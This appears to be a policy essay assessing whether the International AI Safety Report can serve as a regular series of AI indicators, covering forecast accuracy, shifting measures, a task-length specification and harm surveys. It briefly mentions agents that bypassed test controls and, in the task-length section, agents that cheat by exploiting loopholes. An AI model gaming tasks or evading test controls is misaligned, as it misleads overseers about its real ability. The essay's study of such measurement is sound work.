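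The Report was published only about two months after its evidence cut-off, but its FrontierMath forecasts were at least five months old by then. The best FrontierMath score had already risen from 19% to 40% by the end of 2025, before publication. The other statements aged mostly after publication. Readers can allow for that if they know how fast things are changing, but an error about the speed of change makes old evidence more misleading every month.

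Delay affects a statement such as "current systems lack the capabilities" differently, because the statement gives no rate of change. It may stay true for years or become doubtful within a month, and its wording doesn't show which is more likely.

### The limits of a one-year comparison

Most of the statements above are included because something that happened in 2026 bears on them, so the comparison over-represents fast-moving subjects. A statement about a slow change, such as people's growing reliance on AI companions, would probably look more accurate after a year because little would have changed in that time.

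The misses on FrontierMath, programming and task length are closer to one surprise than three, because the same few companies released models that improved at all three. A 50% forecast should also fail about half the time. The experts had underestimated AI performance on several earlier tests as well, which is stronger evidence against them.

The events of 2026 can't show whether the warnings were useful, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If companies added safeguards because of the kind of evidence the Report presented, and those safeguards prevented an attack, the risk would now look exaggerated.

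Accuracy over one year also does not show whose long-term view is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 results about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people expect test scores to rise quickly but still expect human-level AI late, because they think the scores are a poor guide to it. A year of quickly rising scores gives them little reason to change their minds.

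## Whether the Report can serve as a regular series of indicators

The Report does not publish its measurements as a series, so anyone who repeats this comparison for 2027 will have to rebuild most of it by hand. Bengio and colleagues more or less concede this in the 2026 edition, writing that nobody maintains a single, comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities, and that the existing reviews, including their own, are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

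The edition's conclusion is more hopeful. It states that regular assessment makes it possible to track changes over time, and it lists what changed in the year after January 2025. AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level for the first time. Reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks became more frequent and more detailed. Several developers added safeguards against biological misuse. These changes are important, but none of them was identified by measuring the same thing by the same method in both years, so the list shows that something changed but not how much.

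### Seven requirements

A series that could show how much would need the following:

- The definition stays the same, so that a higher value means more of the thing itself.
- Readings come out on dates set in advance, whether or not anything dramatic has happened.
- Readers can compare new values with old ones. If the method has to change, the publisher measures some cases both ways.
- The underlying data are public, so that outsiders can check the calculation.
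- Each value comes with an estimate of its uncertainty.
- A written rule covers corrections, and also when and how a new measure replaces an old one.
- Some organisation has the money and authority to continue for years.

The inflation rate meets these requirements in most rich countries, so employers and unions can tie wages to it years in advance. A government that wanted to write a threshold rule for AI into law would need an indicator of similar quality.

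### Measures kept, changed and dropped

The Report has had two full editions and two Key Updates, which is enough to see what happens to a measure from one issue to the next.

| Measure | 2025 edition | Key Updates | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of training datasets | 2.5 times a year | – | 2.5 times a year |
| Growth of training compute | 4 times a year, for notable models | – | 5 times a year, for the models that use the most compute |
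| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | – | 2 to 6 times a year |
| Task length | – | At 50% success | At 50% and 80%, with a chart for 80% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | About 26% | Absent from the chart of main tests |

Only the first row gives two values that a reader can compare directly, and they match because nobody had measured the growth again and both editions rely on the same study. The differences in the second and third rows mostly reflect a different group of models and a fuller statement of the uncertainty, rather than changes in the world.

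The first chart in the UK government's First Key Update, in October 2025, covered Humanity's Last Exam. Four months later, the 2026 edition charted SWE-bench Verified, MATH, FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond instead. Its section on current capabilities doesn't explain why the edition dropped the Exam, though the many errors in the Exam's answer key would have been a good reason.

Definitions also shift in small ways. In the First Key Update, an asterisk marks a reference if an AI company published it, or if at least 50% of a preprint's authors work for one. In the 2026 edition, the share must be more than half. A preprint with exactly half its authors from industry therefore had an asterisk in October but not in February. Someone who counted asterisks to measure the Report's dependence on industry would see a small drop that came entirely from the new wording.

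The 2026 edition gives several current values for the same measure. At 50% success, the task length is "just over two hours" in one section and 2.5 hours in another. At 80% success, the edition gives 25 minutes, 20 to 30 minutes, and 30 minutes. If task length doubles every seven months, the difference between 2 and 2.5 hours is about two months of progress. The user figures also differ. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly, but almost a billion use general-purpose AI "in their daily lives". Both may be true if the second figure includes occasional users, but whoever writes the next edition will have to guess which one to update.

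### Dates, data and corrections

Full editions have followed the summit calendar instead of a fixed schedule. Key Updates could make the series more regular, but the two so far covered different subjects, so neither subject has had a second update. In the AAP press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio calls the first update a "snapshot" and a "bridge" to the next full report. That is a reasonable aim for a short publication, but it doesn't require later updates to measure the same things.

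The Report depends on outside sources for published data. At least four charts in the 2026 edition, covering test scores, training compute, training costs and AI companies' revenue, come from Epoch AI, so readers who want the numbers can start there. The edition has no statistical appendix, which makes errors easy to miss. According to one caption, the United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024, China 24.2% and the rest of the world 12.3%. These add up to 101%, which is too far over to be a rounding error. The last figure should probably be 11.3%.

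The Report does better on uncertainty. It gives a range for algorithmic efficiency, presents four scenarios for 2030 and lists evidence gaps in every section. But most of the single values people quote from it, such as the fivefold growth in compute, have no margin of error.

The Report also has no list of corrections. The parts of the capability chapter headed "Updates" cover what companies and AI systems have done since January 2025, but don't list which of the earlier edition's figures have changed. If the writers had been required to recalculate every figure based on a revised number, they would have caught the outdated 10,000-fold projection for training compute.

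The Report's mandate may be its main weakness as a regular series of indicators. The Report was first authorised for only one year, which Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, interpret as an implicit admission that later versions might have to look different. Britain has kept the series going since, but a change of government or a budget cut could end its support. A new Chair could also drop any measure that Bengio had established.

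### The Report's own advice on monitoring

In the section on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues recommend that policymakers monitor three "concrete indicators": evaluations on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation, and the emergence of qualitatively new capabilities. They don't promise to track these themselves, but few policymakers could do it alone, and the Report would be an obvious place to publish the results.

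The First Key Update gave scores from three realistic tests of office and web work. The 2026 edition's section on current capabilities mentions newer tests, but gives no scores for them and no later scores for the earlier three. Readers therefore can't tell whether agents got better at realistic work between October and February.

The Report's estimate of the rate of algorithmic innovation comes from one 2024 study. The estimated range is so wide that the published figure would have been the same if the true rate had risen from threefold to fivefold a year. Bengio and colleagues attribute the width to a lack of data on training efficiency, savings when models generate answers, and model design. Companies have much of this data, so better statistics alone would not fix the problem.

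One related measure would be easy to repeat. In a pilot study the edition cites, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances (2018 to 2024) into two. Experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Asking the same question every year would produce a series of expert opinion, which would show whether people close to the evidence were changing their minds, though it would not measure acceleration itself.

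The best starting point for tracking new capabilities is the edition's table of what general-purpose AI can and cannot do according to most experts. Later editions could keep the old list and record when an item moved from one side to the other. The items would need tighter wording, because deciding whether AI had solved a problem needing "novel insight" in 2026 took a good deal of argument. A more usable item would be "An AI system solves at least eight of ten unpublished research questions within 24 hours, as graded by mathematicians." First Proof already runs a test of this kind.

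The Report thus has a workable baseline for one of its three indicators and a rough baseline for another. No new issue has come out since February 2026, so the team hasn't yet had a chance to follow its own advice.

### How Carnegie proposed to divide the work

Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded that no single body could produce an assessment that was fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted. They wrote after a July 2024 workshop that Carnegie, a research institute, held with a group at Oxford. A report gains legitimacy if many governments take part, but each one slows it down and adds topics. Peer review makes the evidence more reliable but excludes much of the newest research and everything that companies keep secret.

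They proposed that the UN produce a broad report every few years, with member states helping to write it, and that an independent group of scientists report every year on only the risks of advanced AI. They considered three hosts for the second report. The network of government AI safety institutes was the logical successor to the British effort but had an uncertain future. The OECD had experience but was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council had fewer geopolitical complications but weaker funding. They suggested that Britain might have to continue the existing process until a new one was ready, and it has.

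The UN instead set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which consists of independent scientists and experts and plans to report every year rather than every few years. Its scope is as broad as Carnegie proposed, with seven domains that include health and education, economic effects, human rights, culture and child safety. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that member states' involvement brings. It's too early to say whether they were right, since the UN Panel has published only a preliminary report.

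The division by subject has worked out roughly as Carnegie hoped, because the 2026 edition narrowed its scope partly to leave room for the UN Panel. The division by speed has not worked out. The Panel's next annual report is due to inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. If the Report's third edition appears before the Geneva summit that June, two yearly assessments chaired or co-chaired by Bengio will come out within weeks of each other, and nothing will be due for most of the following year. Readers would get more from the same effort if the two were published six months apart and shared a few measures.

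The UN Panel also plans thematic briefs on fast-moving issues, which resemble Key Updates. It has already commented between annual reports. IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) covered the Panel's response to the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event. The International AI Safety Report did not publish an issue in those months.

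### Other trackers

Neither body runs the measurements itself, so any series would draw on organisations that do. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models and publishes trend reports, could supply measurements of dangerous skills, which companies have no reason to publish themselves. Stanford University's AI Index collects figures on the AI industry, and its lead author, Nestor Maslej, is one of the Report's core writers.

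| Body | What it could contribute | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | A yearly date, seven domains, access to every government | No second report yet |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests of models | Belongs to one government and houses the Report's secretariat |
| AI Index | Figures on the industry and on countries | Relies partly on Epoch AI's data |
| Epoch AI | Compute, costs, revenue and test scores | Few outsiders check its estimates |
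| OECD Monitor | A monthly count of reported incidents | The count follows press coverage as well as harm |

These trackers are less independent of each other than the table suggests. The country shares that add up to 101% are from the AI Index, but Epoch AI decides which models count as notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of several criteria, such as record performance on a test, more than 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. Although this definition is fixed, it would distort a count over time, because more models pass the $1 million threshold every year as training budgets grow. The number of notable models would therefore rise even if nothing else about them changed. Counts of millionaires have the same problem, which economists address by adjusting the threshold for inflation. The country shares are distorted less, as long as budgets grow at a similar pace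 everywhere.

A government that finds the same trend in the AI Index and the Report may be seeing Epoch AI's data both times, rather than two independent estimates. It would be worth paying a second organisation to produce its own estimates of the two or three most important measures.

### What climate science can and can't offer

Climate science separates assessment from measurement. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, according to Pouget and colleagues, and 195 governments have to approve its summary. Between assessments, climate scientists publish yearly indicators, so the numbers stay up to date while governments debate what the evidence means.

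The separation also protects the numbers from political pressure. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise, but negotiators have less room to change a figure that scientists already publish every year. In a milder dispute over the AI series, Ireland's representative on the expert panel recorded a dissent because the interim report's general tone seemed "excessively negative". A page containing only measurements would give less cause for such complaints, though people could still object to what it measured.

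A temperature reading from 1926 can be compared directly with one from this year, but an AI test stops being useful for tracking progress once systems score near its maximum, as happened with MATH in less than one IPCC cycle. The climate model therefore suits computing power, electricity use and adoption quite well, because their units stay usable over time, while tracking capabilities also requires a rule for replacing tests. Pouget and colleagues also point out that the effects of AI are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national interests.

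### A specification for task length

Task length is the strongest candidate for a capability series because it is measured in working time and testers can add longer tasks as models improve. METR already does most of the work needed to produce such a series. The proposal below is one way to turn that work into a regular indicator, and a publisher could adjust its numbers.

| Item | Specification |
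|---|---|
| Definition | The length, in hours of skilled human work, of software and research tasks that an AI agent completes 80% of the time |
| Models | The best result among all models publicly announced by the reference date, with limited previews marked as such |
| Source | METR, which publishes every result but keeps the tasks secret |
| Dates | Models as of 28 February and 31 August, with publication within six weeks |
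| Cheating | Counts as failure, and METR publishes how often it occurred |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval, plus the reading under a second type of curve |
| Ceiling | An exact value only if at least 20 tasks are longer than the reading, otherwise "more than" the highest length that meets this condition |
| New tasks | METR tests at least five models on both the old and new sets and publishes both results |
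| Corrections | Old values stay visible next to the revised ones |

The dates would make the winter reading available by mid-April, before the UN meeting in May and the Geneva summit in June. An 80% success rate matches the chart in the 2026 edition. It also delays the shortage of long tasks. The task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time has been about five times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, so the 50% measure reaches the limit of the available tasks much sooner.

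The rule for scoring cheating can decide what the series shows. With GPT-5.6 Sol's results, counting cheating as failure would have shown no progress in June 2026, while counting it as success would have shown a more than twentyfold increase. Counting it as failure is the more cautious choice for judging useful work, but it may be too cautious for judging danger, because an agent that finds a loophole has shown some skill. METR should therefore also publish how often agents cheat.

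The uncertainty will be large. Suppose 20 tasks have about the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The standard error of its success rate on those tasks is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

On the curve that fits the 2025 models, a 9-point change corresponds to roughly a factor of two in task length. Ordinary luck on those 20 tasks could therefore look like seven months of progress on the slower trend, or four on the faster one. METR's actual error is smaller because it also fits the curve to shorter and longer tasks, but those tasks help only if the curve has the right shape, and the reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian gives reason to doubt that it does. Using 80 tasks instead of 20 would halve the standard error.

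Adding 20 forty-hour tasks and timing three people on each would take 2,400 hours, well over a year of full-time skilled work. That is a lot for a small research organisation, which would have to repeat the work each time the models caught up.

The rule on new tasks works like the one statisticians use when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Suppose five models are tested on both task sets, and their readings are on average 1.25 times as long on the new set as on the old one. METR can then multiply the old values by 1.25 and continue the series. Without this overlap, the switch would look like about two months of extra progress on the slower trend.

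A test of whether such a specification is precise enough is whether a forecaster could settle a bet with it. For example:

*Will the release for 28 February 2027 give a task length of at least 12 hours at 80% success?*

The answer is yes if the central value is at least 12 hours and no if it is lower. If METR can only report "more than" some length, the answer is yes if that length is at least 12 hours, and the question is void if it is shorter. The question is also void if METR publishes nothing by 30 April. Later corrections don't change the result.

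The 12-hour threshold falls between the two trends. Starting from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported in May 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 8 hours by the end of February, and a four-month doubling time gives about 16.5 hours. The result would therefore be some evidence of which trend has held. The void clause could well apply, because METR has so few long tasks that, without new ones, the faster trend would soon take models past the point where anyone could measure them.

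### Why a harm series is harder

Testers who doubt a measurement of task length can run the model again. They can also test older models, as METR did with GPT-2, a model from 2019, which gave it six years of history at once. Researchers cannot do either with harm, because nobody can go back to 2023 to count the voice-clone frauds that victims never reported. A series on harm therefore has to begin when somebody starts collecting the data.

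Sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent are a favourable case, since AI's part in the harm is clear. The survey of 16,000 people in ten countries that Bengio and colleagues cite could be the first point in a series. Assuming random samples, a repeat of the same size could detect a change of about a third of a percentage point in the 2.2% figure, which would be precise enough to be useful. For a single country with 1,600 respondents, however, the rate would have to rise from 2.2% to about 3.2% before the change could be distinguished from chance. A national parliament that wanted to know whether its new law had worked would need a much larger survey.

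The question also needs new wording. As reported, 2.2% of people said that someone had made such images of them. A person who truthfully says yes in 2025 will have to say yes again in 2030, so the figure could hardly fall even if the abuse stopped. A series would have to ask about the past twelve months, which would produce a much smaller figure and therefore require more respondents. The share of victims who don't know about the images may also change as people learn to look for them.

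Most harms lack even these advantages. For fraud, the publisher would also have to decide how much of a loss to attribute to AI. Banks, police and victims would each give a different total, and recent totals would rise over time because some victims report months later. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the count depends on which companies investigate and what they disclose. A margin of error calculated from the sample would not cover any of these problems, because it measures random sampling error, not bias in the reporting.

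Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of use as well as a count of harm. AI companies could help with the count of use, and several have begun to publish data on how people use their models after release. The EU's Code of Practice adds another source, since its signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. If the Office published yearly totals by type of harm and by company, the totals would be too low, but the undercount might stay roughly constant. For now, two or three repeated surveys would probably produce better evidence than a larger incident database.

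### The case for changing the questions

Too much continuity could make the Report less informative. If it had fixed its indicators in January 2025, it would very likely have put training compute near the top, just as that was becoming a poorer guide to what models can do. Instead, the Report described the change and shifted its focus, which is what governments should want from a group of experts. Without fixed indicators, it was also free to take up AI companions in the First Key Update and cover them in the 2026 edition.

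Bengio and colleagues also write that AI systems perform so unevenly that it is difficult to assess their capabilities with a single metric, which is a reason to distrust any headline number. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Reporting a headline number to a decimal place would make it look more widely applicable than it is. The more than 30 governments and organisations that nominate experts to the Report include Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. A minister in Nairobi who reads that AI agents can do three-hour tasks would learn something about American-style software work but very little about how the same model would handle a Swahili-speaking farmer's question.

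Once governments track a test's published scores, developers also have a reason to train for the test, and scores then rise faster than ability. Keeping the tasks secret reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because developers can still train on similar tasks.

These are good arguments against replacing the Report with a table, but weaker ones against adding a table to it. The writers already look up most of the figures, and sometimes had the data for a consistent series but didn't print it, as with the survey of software developers. An appendix of eight or ten measures, with definitions, dates and a note wherever a method had changed, would take a few pages of a 220-page document. The main text could still cover whatever questions the writers thought most important that year, and explain why a measure in the appendix had stopped being useful.

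Officials short of time would read the appendix's table and skip the explanation, so the choice of measures would carry more political weight than any paragraph does now. Governments that currently only comment on drafts might press for a say in that choice, particularly if a threshold rule depended on it. It would be safer to agree on the list of measures and the rule for replacing items before any law refers to them.
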